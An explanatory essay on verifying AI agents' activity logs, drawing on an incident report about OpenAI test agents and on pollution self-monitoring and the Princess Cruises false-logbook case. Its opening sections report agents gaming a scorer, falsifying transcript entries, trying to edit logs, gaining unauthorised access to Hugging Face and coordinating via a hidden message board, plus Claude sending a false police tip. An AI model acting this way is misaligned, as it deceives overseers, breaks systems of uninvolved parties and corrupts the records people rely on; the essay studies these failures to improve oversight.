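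The agents wanted to fool an automatic scorer. They had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had found the answer by cheating, but OpenAI had not turned on any such check. At least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. The researchers found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to deceive people.

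These entries were false when written, not altered later, so no signature or hash chain would have exposed them. The agents falsified them without the provider's knowledge, so even a deployer that fully trusts a provider's staff has some reason to check an agent's log against other records.

Every false entry that the researchers found was a small and obvious test. They looked for subtler cases, and for agents that had falsified many entries to achieve something, and found neither. They had several reasons to think that larger falsification was unlikely:

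- Tampering that hides all trace of itself is much harder than the tests they saw, so they would have expected to find some attempts in between.
- The method that the agents developed left its preparations visible in the transcript.
- They saw no messages on the board announcing a greater success, although they did not search for these thoroughly.

Many agents also wanted to remove earlier entries, which would have compromised the integrity of the records. Some edited log files they could reach, but OpenAI's transcripts came from a different source, as the agents usually suspected. The researchers saw no successful edit of these transcripts by 13 July.

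The investigators could not rule out that they had missed a skilful falsification, which would be designed to be hard to see in the transcript. Their automated search also missed some of the simple cases, so 7% is probably an underestimate. The inquiry did not cover the period between 13 and 19 July, when agents gained much wider access to OpenAI's systems that might have let them edit transcripts retrospectively.

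On the same day, OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it had observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the 96 transcripts. OpenAI may have meant only that no agent changed a stored log, or that its graders and monitors use different logs from the ones it gave the researchers. Wijk and colleagues had guessed that a scorer would read the same transcripts they did. They had not seen OpenAI's report before it was published, and neither document explains the discrepancy.

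The agents discussed their plans openly in their private reasoning, which must have made the false entries easier to find. Anthropic's customers, for example, could not use such reasoning to find false entries, because their transcripts omit it.

AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), far too much for three people to read. The agents made errors that the researchers sometimes took a long time to notice, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

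### What Hugging Face could see for itself

Hugging Face had begun its own investigation before anyone knew that OpenAI was involved. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company's monitoring software detected the intrusion by connecting suspicious signals across its systems. By 16 July, the company had a log of more than 17,000 events and had traced how the intruder got in.

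Hugging Face later published a fuller timeline of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The company reconstructed the actions mainly from logs that the agents had left on a third party's computing environment, which they had taken over and used as a base. It recovered those logs while stopping the attack and matched the actions with records from its own platform.

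OpenAI controlled none of these records, so it could not have edited them. They were less well protected against the agents, which had administrator rights on the computer they used as a base and, according to OpenAI, gained full control of at least one of Hugging Face's production machines. The 17,600 actions are the ones that Hugging Face recovered, and it gives no estimate of the total.

Hugging Face also used AI for the analysis. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests containing real attack code, so it switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. This meant its analysis did not depend on the company whose agents had attacked it, but that was luck, because Hugging Face did not yet know which company it was.

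Hugging Face's records were good evidence of what happened on its own systems, but much weaker evidence of who did it and why. On 16 July the company could not identify the model. Its timeline refers to a single agent, but the transcripts showed hundreds. It inferred that the agent wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded from the agents' reasoning that most of them mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. An automated review of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour classed this as the main aim of about 60, and getting solutions or other agents' transcripts as the main aim of about 30. The researchers did not check that review closely, but a victim that sees only the effects of an attack could not have distinguished between these motives at all.

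Each company had only part of the evidence, and they connected their investigations by comparing records. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because the attacker had used them. In its own investigation, it had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory system and the same outside storage account.

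Wijk and colleagues do not report a full comparison of Hugging Face's record of 17,600 actions with OpenAI's transcripts. That would have been a stronger test than the message board, because different organisations assembled the two records. The researchers used both companies' timelines for some technical details and concentrated on the agents' behaviour.

Such a comparison would have been difficult because OpenAI's transcripts gave only an approximate start and end time for each run. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct when every action happened with the time and computing power available. The researchers estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to see the current time, for instance in a reply from a website. In tests on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. A deployer can avoid this problem by checking before an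 incident that its provider's log records the time of each action.

### Objections to the terms

Critics argued that the inquiry was too small and too narrow. OpenAI had chosen the dates it covered, which left out the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The researchers could not run the main model, and they relied on analysis by a model that had taken part in the attack. Some critics also said the report was not independent, because OpenAI could redact it and could decline to invite the same people next time. They wanted a neutral body with access and editorial freedom like those of US air-crash investigators.

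Wijk and colleagues accept part of this. They write that METR depends on good relationships with AI companies and that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and they acknowledge that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. However, they stand by their substantive conclusions and argue that OpenAI was forthcoming and set a strong precedent by voluntarily sharing so much.

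The fixed dates and questions limit the report's scope but do not make its findings less accurate. The dependence on OpenAI's goodwill is more worrying. The arrangement partly resembles an audit in which the audited firm chooses and pays the auditor, although METR took no fee. But the report contains findings that are awkward for OpenAI, including the falsified transcripts and the poor coverage of OpenAI's first selection. This suggests OpenAI did not use its powers to suppress the main results, though outsiders cannot tell what the researchers might have written under different terms.

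On 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR proposed a more thorough kind of inquiry in *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to record such incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. Investigators would ask what the agents did and why, whether training had encouraged it, and whether the company's planned remedies would work.

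| METR's proposal | What the inquiry had |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main research model |
| Complete transcripts, or the means to reproduce the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, with a little over 90% of activity on the board |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searches of training data for similar incidents | None, because training was out of scope |
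| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

METR also accepted that narrower investigations could establish basic facts sooner, and the August report is best read as one of these. Deployers have no right to either kind of investigation. OpenAI invited the researchers after a public scandal involving another well-known company, and a law firm with one missing email would be unlikely to get a similar inquiry.

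### Records that nobody acted on in time

OpenAI had evidence of the problem well before the attack. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July, heavy use by the agents took Artifactory down, and OpenAI found that they had gained administrator access. It fixed the flaw that had allowed this and resumed the tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI's report, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand the significance of the message board.

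OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning. It estimates that the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI made this estimate with hindsight, but it is plausible given how openly the agents discussed what they were doing.

Anthropic had a similar problem on a smaller scale. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, it reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, during tests and internal work. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

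In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

Anthropic eventually identified the tip, so it presumably had a usable record of the session all along. A more complete or better protected log would not have helped the police sooner, because nobody had looked at the relevant entry.

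## Power plants that measure their own emissions

US power plants also keep the records that others use to judge them, but a regulator reads those records every quarter. When a regulated firm measures and reports its own compliance, this is called self-monitoring. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first published the rules for it, Part 75 of Title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations, in January 1993 for its Acid Rain Program. Other emissions-trading programmes have since adopted the same monitoring, according to EPA's *Part 75 Emissions Monitoring Technical Questions and Answers* (2025).

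Under the Acid Rain Program, EPA caps total sulphur dioxide emissions and divides the cap into allowances of one ton each. A plant must hold at least one allowance for each ton it emitted that year. If it under-reports by 100 tons, it needs 100 fewer allowances, so it has a financial reason to make its readings look low.

### How EPA checks a plant's readings

The plant installs and runs its own monitors, which continuously measure the gas going up the stack. Software then works out the emissions for each hour. EPA's *Plain English Guide to the Part 75 Rule* (2009) describes several regular tests of the equipment:

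- Every day, the plant feeds the monitor two gases of known concentration. For sulphur dioxide, each reading must be correct to within 5% of the monitor's span, a value set at or just above the highest concentration expected.
- Every quarter, the plant repeats this with three concentrations.
- Once or twice a year, testers measure the stack gas by a separate reference method and compare the results with the monitor's. A monitor that agrees closely needs only one such test a year.
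- Every quarter, software compares the reported gas flow with the plant's output. If the flow reading drifted down while the plant generated as much electricity as before, the ratio would change.

If a plant misses a test deadline or its monitor fails a test, the plant has to treat its readings as missing data until the monitor passes. It therefore gains nothing by skipping a test it expects to fail.

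The plant sends EPA its hourly data within 30 days of the end of each quarter, with a signed statement that the data are complete and accurate. EPA's software checks the file, and a serious error keeps the data out of the official accounts until an EPA analyst resolves it with the plant. Another program looks for warning signs, such as long periods of downtime or many failed calibrations, and helps choose which plants to inspect. State and local agencies carry out most of these inspections. In the most thorough ones, agency staff test the monitor themselves, but EPA acknowledges that some agencies lack the equipment or expertise to do this.

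Most of these checks are better at finding faulty equipment than dishonest staff. Plant staff carry out or arrange the routine tests, and they know the date of the reference test because the plant must notify the authorities in advance. Someone who adjusted a monitor to read low could in principle correct it for the test. The comparison of gas flow with electricity output is harder to cheat because the two figures have to stay consistent all year.

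There is some evidence that automatic checks improve self-reporting. Gray, Shadbegian and Wolverton (2026), in *Evidence of How Electronic Reporting and Automated Auditing Affects Regulatory Compliance*, studied a programme that introduced electronic reporting and automated auditing for facilities that discharge pollutants. Reports became more complete and discharges fell, but the facilities reported more violations, plausibly because their earlier reports had left some out.

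### What a missing hour costs

Monitors break down, and a plant could also switch one off when emissions were about to rise. Part 75 requires a plant to report a figure for every hour it burns fuel. If it has no valid reading, whatever the reason, it must use a substitute figure that the regulation prescribes.

The substitute depends on how reliable the monitor has been. eCFR's *Determination of monitor data availability for standard missing data procedures*, from the US government's online edition of its regulations, defines this reliability as a percentage. For a plant with a long enough record, it is

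availability = 100 × (hours with valid data in the last 8,760 operating hours) / 8,760.

A year has 8,760 hours, so a plant that runs without a break can lose 438 hours of emissions data before its data availability falls below 95%.

eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* gives the substitutes. Suppose that a coal plant's sulphur dioxide monitor fails for 12 hours. It read 400 parts per million (ppm) in the hour before the failure and 420 in the hour after. Over the previous 720 valid hours, the 95th percentile was 560 ppm and the highest reading was 700. The plant's maximum potential concentration, a worst-case figure set in advance, is 2,000 ppm. Suppose also that the flow monitor is still working and that every 100 ppm amounts to half a ton of sulphur dioxide an hour. The figures are invented, but the rule gives these results:

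| Availability | Substitute for each missing hour | Concentration | Tons charged for the 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Average of the hours before and after | 410 ppm | 24.6 |
| 90% to just under 95% | 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, or the average of the hours before and after if that is higher | 560 ppm | 33.6 |
| 80% to just under 90% | Highest reading in the last 720 valid hours | 700 ppm | 42 |
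| Below 80% | Maximum potential concentration | 2,000 ppm | 120 |

If the plant really emitted 410 ppm throughout, it would need no extra allowances in the first case and about 95 in the last. Long failures also cost more. At 95% availability or above, a plant whose monitor fails for more than 24 hours has to use the average or the 90th percentile, whichever is higher. Software recalculates availability for every missing hour, so a long failure can push the plant into a more expensive band before it ends.

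The gap counts against the plant because the plant keeps the record and can best prevent gaps. EPA does not have to prove that the plant switched off the monitor deliberately, or even that emissions were high. The plant therefore has a reason to repair monitors quickly and perhaps to buy a spare, since no substitution is needed when an approved backup monitor supplies valid data.

The rule is lenient towards plants with good records, and a dishonest plant could exploit this. If the concentration in the example had really been 700 ppm for all 12 hours, a plant with 95% availability would report 24.6 tons instead of 42. It could repeat this over several short failures until it had used up its 438 hours. Part 75 limits this for plants with equipment that removes sulphur dioxide. They must have operating data showing that the equipment was working during the gap, or report the maximum potential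 concentration.

The rule also doesn't correct for a monitor that runs but reads low. Because it penalizes gaps, it may even give a plant a reason to invent readings, so the rule depends on the reference tests and inspections to catch false readings.

### Chinese plants' readings compared with satellite data

In China, as in the US, power plants run the monitors on their own stacks. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared the monitors' readings with data from a NASA satellite, which the plants could not influence.

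China introduced stricter limits for existing coal plants on 1 July 2014. The sulphur dioxide limit fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre in most areas, and to 50 in heavily polluted and populous "key regions". The researchers collected hourly readings from 256 plants in four provinces, from November 2013 to July 2016. For the satellite comparison, they used 35 fairly isolated plants, so that the satellite would mostly detect each plant's own emissions. Each had at least half of the generating capacity within 35 kilometres.

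| Area | Change in plants' own readings | Change in satellite data |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the key regions | −32.5 | −20.8 |
| Key regions | −50.9 | +0.4 |

The figures are in log points, which are close to percentages for small changes, though a fall of 50.9 log points is about 40%. Outside the key regions, the plants' reports and the satellite data both showed a clear improvement. In the key regions, the plants reported a larger improvement, but the satellite detected none.

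Karplus and colleagues tested several innocent explanations. To check whether increased emissions from other power plants nearby explained the pattern, they used only plants with at least 70% of local capacity. The pattern remained, as it did when they left out the winter months, when heating boilers run. Readings from other factories within 35 kilometres showed no significant change. The researchers also repeated the analysis with a false deadline a year after the real one, when no limit changed, and found no comparable fall.

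The study could not rule out the explanation that plants moved production to dirtier units without monitors. If they did, the record would be incomplete even if every reading was accurate. Some gaps in the data also looked selective. In the key regions, plants reported much better compliance after periods of missing data, which averaged 19 days, than before them. Plants elsewhere showed little change.

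The evidence from the key regions is fairly thin, with 190 monthly observations (compared with 711 from elsewhere) that probably come from fewer than ten plants. Given the margin of error, the satellite result is consistent with a real fall of up to about 19 log points. But if the satellite had detected the same share of the reported improvement as it did elsewhere, it would have shown a fall of about 33 log points. Some plants therefore seem likely to have overstated their improvement, although the study cannot identify which ones.

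Falsification was also far from universal. After the deadline, plants in the key regions reported breaking the new limit in about half of all hours, and a plant inventing its data would be unlikely to report so many violations. Karplus and colleagues note that the penalties for falsifying data had historically been lower than those for exceeding the limit. A plant that could not meet the limit might have found it cheaper to falsify its data than to report the violation.

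The problem has continued past that deadline. *Monitoring by Monitoring* (2026), a study of third-party auditing in China, starts from the concern that firms have enough technical control over their monitors to produce "favorable but inaccurate readings". Using outside operators may not be enough to solve this. China has assigned outside firms to run cities' air-monitoring stations, and *Strategic Capture of Monitors* finds that some cities then bought more from the firm assigned to them. Pollution dropped around the time they signed the contracts, which could mean that the firms reported lower readings in return for the business. A deployer that hires a company to check a provider's log should therefore ask what else that company sells to the provider.

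### US air monitors that run every sixth day

A record can mislead even when every entry is accurate. Besides the monitors in power-plant stacks, the US has a network that measures the air people breathe. State and local governments run it, and EPA uses the results to decide whether each county meets national standards. A county that fails faces stricter rules for its factories and can lose federal money for roads.

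Many of the network's monitors for particulate matter (tiny particles in the air) run only one day in six to save money, and EPA publishes the dates a year ahead. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to examine pollution on the other five days at 1,193 monitoring sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013.

The air contained 1.6% less particulate pollution on monitored days than on unmonitored ones, a small difference that is about the same as the one between weekdays and weekends. But the gap exceeded 7% in counties whose readings in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and almost disappeared in counties whose air had recently been clean.

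A six-day cycle makes innocent explanations unlikely, because neither the weather nor the working week follows one. Zou found no such pattern where nobody had a reason to create it, either around monitors that ran every day or around monitors that followed the six-day calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. When 490 monitoring sites closed during the study, the difference disappeared because pollution rose on the days that had been monitored and hardly changed on the others. This suggests that somebody had been holding pollution down on monitored days.

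It is less clear who was responsible. Local governments seem to have played some part, since they were 10% more likely to issue public warnings on days when the monitors were running. These warnings asked people to drive less and save energy. However, the increase accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data. Large differences were also more common in counties with many wood-product factories, which often have spare capacity and can shift production between days.

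Satellite measurements have their own errors. Meredith Fowlie, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told Undark that satellite-based estimates of pollution are "informed guesses" (*States May Seek to Hide Air Pollution From EPA, Experts Suggest*, 2022). These errors matter less for Zou's result, because an instrument that always reads too high or too low at a given place would do so on both monitored and unmonitored days.

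At monitors that ran one day in three, the difference was less than 0.3%, too small to distinguish from chance. More frequent checks therefore seem to help a lot, although Zou found signs that these monitors could also be gamed in some places. Random dates would also help, but they are awkward for monitors that need staff to collect filters, and local governments would still have to know the dates to send the staff.

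A deployer that tests an agent's log with known actions faces a similar problem. If it runs the tests from the same account on the first Monday of every month, the provider could learn to log that account carefully. Volkswagen likewise programmed cars to lower their emissions when the software detected an official test.

### Monitors that stopped before bad air

Other monitors in the same US network are supposed to run every day, but they can miss up to 25% of their required samples each quarter and still meet EPA's target. EPA generally ignores the missing days, which is almost the reverse of the rule for power plants. Ignoring them amounts to assuming that the air was no worse on those days than on the days with readings.

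Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, investigated whether local agencies took advantage of this. They began with a monitor on the roof of a fire station in Jersey City, near New York. In September 2013, officials closed two of the three lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge as political revenge, causing huge traffic jams. The monitor recorded nothing for 13 days around that time, its longest gap in ten years. EPA blamed an equipment malfunction.

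The researchers could not establish why the monitor had failed that week, so they examined its behaviour over seven years. Local agencies issue public alerts when they forecast bad air quality, so the alerts show when an agency expected high readings. The monitor normally produced data on 88% of days. On the day of an alert and the day before, that share fell by almost 29 percentage points, or about a third.

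There were only 21 alerts, so the fall might have been a coincidence. To find out, the researchers picked 21 random dates 5,000 times and measured the change in the monitor's data around each set. Only 1.4% of the sets produced a change as large as the real one.

They then applied the test to 1,359 monitors in 167 counties, covering six pollutants. Even if every agency were honest, about 68 monitors would look suspicious by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The researchers allowed for this and still found 14 metropolitan areas with clusters of monitors that tended to stop around alerts. Monitors in counties that had failed the national standards were 64% more likely to show the pattern than monitors elsewhere in the same state.

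Mu and colleagues considered several innocent explanations:

- Bad weather might both trap pollution and disable monitors. But when the researchers trained statistical models to predict missing days from the weather, the models did no better than assuming that no day would be missing.
- An agency sometimes discards data after a failed quality check. This usually removes a long block of readings, which would not produce a short gap around an alert.
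- EPA officials suggested that agencies might take monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for the coming pollution. The researchers replied that such maintenance would still have made the monitors miss the worst days.

Maintenance is hard to rule out as the explanation for any one monitor, because the study shows when monitors stopped but not why. Whatever the reason, the record makes the air look cleaner than it was.

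The researchers also used other monitors within 20 miles to estimate some of the missing readings. For fine particles, this filled 39% of the gaps. At the suspicious monitors, the estimates exceeded the level of the annual standard on 23% of the missing days. EPA could use estimates like these in place of missing readings, which would remove much of the benefit of switching off a monitor.

These studies suggest that some record-keepers who are allowed to leave gaps do so when an honest entry would hurt them. A contract that lets an AI provider lose 5% of an agent's log entries for any reason would give the provider the same freedom. The studies don't prove that the stricter rule for power plants works, because none of them compared it directly with the looser one.

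### A missing-data rule for agent logs

To apply a rule like Part 75 to an agent's log, a deployer would first need to know how many entries to expect. For a power plant, that is the number of hours in which it burned fuel. An operator would find it hard to hide an hour of operation, because somebody received the electricity the plant generated. An agent may take three actions in an hour or three thousand, so its running time is little help in working out how many entries are missing.

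For some actions, the deployer can use its own systems to count how many entries the log should contain. If a law firm's mail gateway delivered 1,000 emails from the agent last month and the provider's log has matching entries for 985, the log's availability for emails is 98.5%. For work inside the provider's sandbox, the provider's invoice might help. A provider that charges for each call to the model has a reason to count every call, and would lose money by leaving one out of both the log and the bill. But the invoice has to list usage in enough detail to compare with the log, and both figures still come from the provider. Sequence numbers would also help to reveal missing entries, if the software assigns them before an entry can go missing.

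The second requirement is a penalty for each gap. EPA can impose one by regulation, but a deployer would have to put it in the contract. The simplest version is a refund that grows as availability falls. Another is a presumption against the provider in any dispute, so that if an email has no log entry, the provider has to show that somebody approved it.

Part 75's maximum potential concentration also has a rough equivalent in everything the agent had permission to do. If a hospital's agent could open 400 patient files and its log has no entries for an hour, the hospital could assume that the agent opened all 400, investigate on that basis and charge the provider for the extra work. This would be harsh for a single short gap, so the contract could follow Part 75 and reserve the worst-case assumption for providers whose logs are often incomplete. The assumption would also give the hospital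 a reason to restrict the agent's permissions, since it would have only 20 files to investigate if the agent had access to only 20.

The provider should not have to pay for gaps that the deployer causes, for example by switching off telemetry export or losing its own copy. The contract would therefore need to specify whose record is used to decide who caused a gap. A small deployer may be unable to get such terms.

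A heavy penalty for gaps would also give a dishonest provider a reason to fill them with invented entries, just as a power plant operator might invent a reading. The deployer would need something like the reference test to catch these entries. The deployer could compare a sample of entries with its own records, and have the agent carry out known actions at times the provider cannot predict.

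## False records at sea and on the road: Princess Cruises and Volkswagen

For years, engineers on the cruise ship *Caribbean Princess* pumped oily water into the sea through a bypass and falsely logged that it had gone through the proper equipment. Sometimes they ran clean seawater through that equipment so that its data would match the log. The ship's operator, Princess Cruise Lines, admitted this in a statement of facts attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016).

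### What the crew must record

Water collects in the bilges, the lowest part of a ship, and mixes with oil leaking from the engines. MARPOL, the international treaty on pollution from ships, allows a ship to pump this water overboard only if it contains no more than 15 parts per million of oil and the ship's filtering and monitoring equipment is working. Otherwise the crew has to burn the waste or pay a port to take it.

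The crew keeps a log of this work called the Oil Record Book. The US rules, set out in eCFR's *Oil Record Book*, apply to most ships of 400 gross tons or more. The crew must record every discharge of bilge water, disposal of oil residue, refuelling and failure of the filtering equipment, including the reason for the failure. They must also explain any accidental discharge in writing. The officer in charge signs each operation and the ship's master signs each completed page.

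*Guidance for Recording of Operations in the Oil Record Book Part I*, from IMO, the United Nations agency for shipping, also tells crews to write entries in chronological order and leave no full lines empty, which makes it harder to insert one later. These rules protect the book's integrity fairly well for a paper log, but they don't stop an officer from signing a false entry.

When a foreign ship docks in the United States, Coast Guard inspectors can board it and read the book. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Information* (2016), the document that charged Princess, they rely on the book and on the crew's statements to judge whether the ship handles its waste properly. They can compare the book with several other records. Crew members regularly measure the liquid in each tank, which they call taking soundings. The discharge equipment keeps its own data, and a port that accepts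 waste can issue a receipt. The figures should fit a simple balance:

waste in the tanks now = waste before + waste produced − waste discharged − waste burned or taken ashore.

If the book lists a discharge of 10 cubic metres but the tank lost 30, the crew has 20 cubic metres to explain.

### A legal discharge staged with seawater

The *Caribbean Princess* had three oil monitors. The last was in a locked metal cage known as the White Box, along with a meter that recorded how much liquid went overboard. If any monitor detected too much oil, a valve was supposed to send the water back to a tank.

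On 26 August 2013, about 23 nautical miles off the English coast, the engineers pumped about 16 cubic metres of oily water from a holding tank. A hose and a bypass pipe carried it to a tank for waste water from sinks, showers and kitchens, and from there it went into the sea. Meanwhile, they ran seawater through the oil separator and the White Box. They then recorded a legal discharge from the holding tank in the Oil Record Book instead of the real one.

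The meter correctly recorded that liquid, in this case seawater, had passed through it. Nobody had to alter its data, because the engineers had staged the event it measured. A digital signature on every reading would have been valid. The seawater also helped the records balance, because the meter showed a discharge that accounted for the oily water missing from the tank. An agent's log could mislead in the same way. If an agent deletes a program's failing tests and runs the rest, its log will accurately record that all tests passed.

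The engineers could not make every record on the ship agree, however.

| Record of 26 August | Contents | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Oil Record Book | A legal discharge from the holding tank | The ship's engineers |
| White Box data | Liquid passing overboard through the proper equipment | A meter that the engineers had fed with seawater |
| Engine-room computer | A fall of about 46 cubic metres in the holding tank in 100 minutes | A tank gauge |
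| Sounding sheets | A fall in the holding tank | Handwritten measurements by four crew members |
| Photographs and video | The hose and the bypass pipe | A junior engineer's phone |

The junior engineer, who was on his second contract with Princess, saw the hose, took pictures and checked the engine-room computer. The tank was emptying far too quickly for a legal discharge, because the separator could process at most 5 cubic metres an hour. The oil readings were also unusually steady and free of alarms, which suggested that somebody was feeding the monitor clean water.

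The computer overstated the fall by about 30 cubic metres because nobody had updated it after a change to the tank years earlier. But even the true volume, 16 cubic metres, would have taken the separator at least three hours and twelve minutes to process. An independent record can therefore expose a false one even if it is imperfect. It helps to compare times and rates as well as totals, because a forger who gets the total right may forget how long the work should have taken.

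The engineer reported the discharge to Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency and resigned when the ship reached Southampton. The agency inspected the ship on 28 August, but the senior engineers had heard about the inspection beforehand, removed the bypass pipe and told their subordinates to lie. Afterwards the chief engineer held a sham meeting about the allegations in the engine control room, which had an audio recorder for use in accident investigations. He held up a sign reading "LA is listening", a reference to the company's headquarters near Los Angeles. The recorder, like the White Box, would have recorded something staged to mislead.

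### A check that compared the log with its own source

The illegal discharges began in 2005, a year after the ship entered service, and were regular and frequent from 2011. The charges list eleven Coast Guard inspections between May 2010 and February 2013 at which the ship had a false Oil Record Book available. The Court Appointed Monitor (2018), a lawyer who later supervised the company for the court, writes that company auditors, outside auditors and government inspectors all failed to detect the crimes.

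For years, environmental officers on all Princess ships routinely compared the Oil Record Book with the White Box data and found only occasional arithmetic errors. They found nothing else because engineers had been copying the White Box figures into the book, so the officers were comparing the meter's data with a copy of itself. The engineers were supposed to calculate the entries from tank measurements, so that the White Box could serve as a separate check. Some of them may have copied its figures because they believed its meter was more accurate.

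The sounding sheets would have been a much better comparison, because other crew members wrote them by hand during each four-hour watch. Most environmental officers did not review these sheets, and some may not have known they existed. A deployer could make the same mistake by checking an agent's log against a dashboard that the provider builds from that log.

The chief engineer apparently wanted to save money. A barge was due to collect other oily waste in France the next day, but according to one of his subordinates, he said that emptying this tank as well would cost too much. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Princess Cruise Lines To Pay Largest-Ever Criminal Penalty For Deliberate Vessel Pollution* reports that the company admitted its managers on shore had supervised the ship too weakly to prevent or detect the crimes, but it does not claim that they ordered the discharges.

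### Why prosecutors charged the false book

In December 2016 Princess pleaded guilty to seven felonies. Four were for failing to keep an accurate Oil Record Book, and two were for obstructing Coast Guard inspections by having the false book ready for inspectors. The seventh was conspiracy, which covered both the records and illegal discharges in US waters.

The emphasis on the book is partly due to jurisdiction. The *Caribbean Princess* was registered in Bermuda, and the discharge on 26 August took place off England. Countries normally leave discharges by foreign ships outside their waters to the country of registration, and the U.S. Code's *Penalties for violations* allows American officials to refer cases to that country. But the ship carried its false book into American ports, where US law required it to be accurate.

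A false record book is also easier to prove than an illegal discharge. Oil disperses, so investigators may be unable to establish where a ship released it. Even in the agreed statement, prosecutors claimed only that some of the discharges "likely" occurred in US waters. They were sure the book was false because inspectors could compare it with the soundings.

A deployer's contract could similarly make a false or missing log entry a breach in itself. The deployer would then not have to prove what harm the agent did during the hour the entry should have covered, or which country the provider's servers were in.

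### A million dollars for the engineer

The US law on pollution from ships allows a court to give up to half of a fine to the person whose information led to the conviction. Princess paid $40 million in total, but the award was based only on the four counts about the Oil Record Book, each of which carried a $500,000 fine. The court gave the engineer half of that $2 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Line Ordered to Pay $40 Million for Illegal Dumping of Oil*. In another case, against a German shipping company and one of its officers, four crew members shared about half of the roughly $1 million in fines.

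Such awards make sense for ships because the people who know about a false entry are often junior crew members, who could lose their jobs by reporting it. But an award doesn't guarantee that anyone will come forward. Congress introduced it in 1987, yet the discharges from the *Caribbean Princess* continued for eight years before the engineer reported them. Investigators also found that crews on four other Princess ships had diluted oily water with seawater to avoid setting off the monitors, and had pumped contaminated spills overboard without recording them. Many crew members knew, but the Court Appointed Monitor found no sign that any of them had tried to stop or report it.

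An AI provider's staff may have even less opportunity than a ship's crew to notice false records. Several people had to move hoses and pumps around the engine room, but one programmer could make a harness omit a type of entry.

### Five years of outside audits

In April 2017 the court put Princess on probation for five years. Its parent company, Carnival, had to pay for an outside auditor and the monitor. The programme covered every Carnival ship authorised to operate in US waters, which came to 75 by the end of the first year.

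Carnival had already pleaded guilty in 2002 to falsifying records to hide pollution from six ships. The resulting compliance programme still applied to the *Caribbean Princess* when the illegal discharges began in 2005. In 2004 a former vice-president at Holland America Line, another Carnival company, pleaded guilty to delivering false reports under that compliance programme about an audit programme that did not exist.

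In the first year of the new probation, the monitor's team visited more than twenty ships and offices and conducted hundreds of interviews. It found no repeat of the original crime, but Carnival reported four falsifications:

- An environmental officer had recorded training that the captain and others had not completed, and had given the wrong training dates for 172 crew members.
- An environmental officer on another ship had falsified training records.
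- An engineer had taken parts out of an oil separator and made a false entry in the maintenance system.
- An engineering team had recorded the cleaning of an oil monitor that nobody had cleaned.

Records were also missing. Six of one ship's Oil Record Books could not be found. The hazardous-waste log on the *Caribbean Princess* lacked a page covering ten days, and the company had not explained why. Cruise Law News' *Court Appointed Monitor Carnival Continues to Violate Air Emission Laws* (2020) summarises a later report by the monitor, which describes a logbook altered with "randomly adjusted numbers".

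These cases don't show that record-keeping was getting worse. The monitor warns that a ship may report more incidents simply because its crew is more honest about them. A deployer should be similarly careful when judging a provider that discloses many faults in its logs, since a competitor that discloses none may not have looked for them.

Carnival also sent teams to ships to prepare them for the independent inspections, without telling the court. Court documents showed that one purpose was to avoid bad findings, though such preparation can also fix real problems. When the visits came to light in December 2017, the judge ordered Carnival to stop them, but it soon began a second undisclosed programme. In 2019 it admitted six violations of probation, two of which concerned these visits, and paid another $20 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Princess Cruise Lines and its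 Parent Company Plead Guilty to Environmental Probation*. The settlement added 15 audits a year to the existing 37 or so.

Princess was convicted of violating probation a second time in January 2022. It had not set up an independent office for internal investigations, and management had influenced and delayed draft reports. The company paid $1 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Princess Cruise Lines Pleads Guilty to Second Revocation of Probation*.

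The fines were small for a company of this size. According to Seitz (2022), the judge who supervised the probation, the company earned three to four billion dollars a year in profit before the pandemic, so the original $40 million fine was about 1% of one year's profit.

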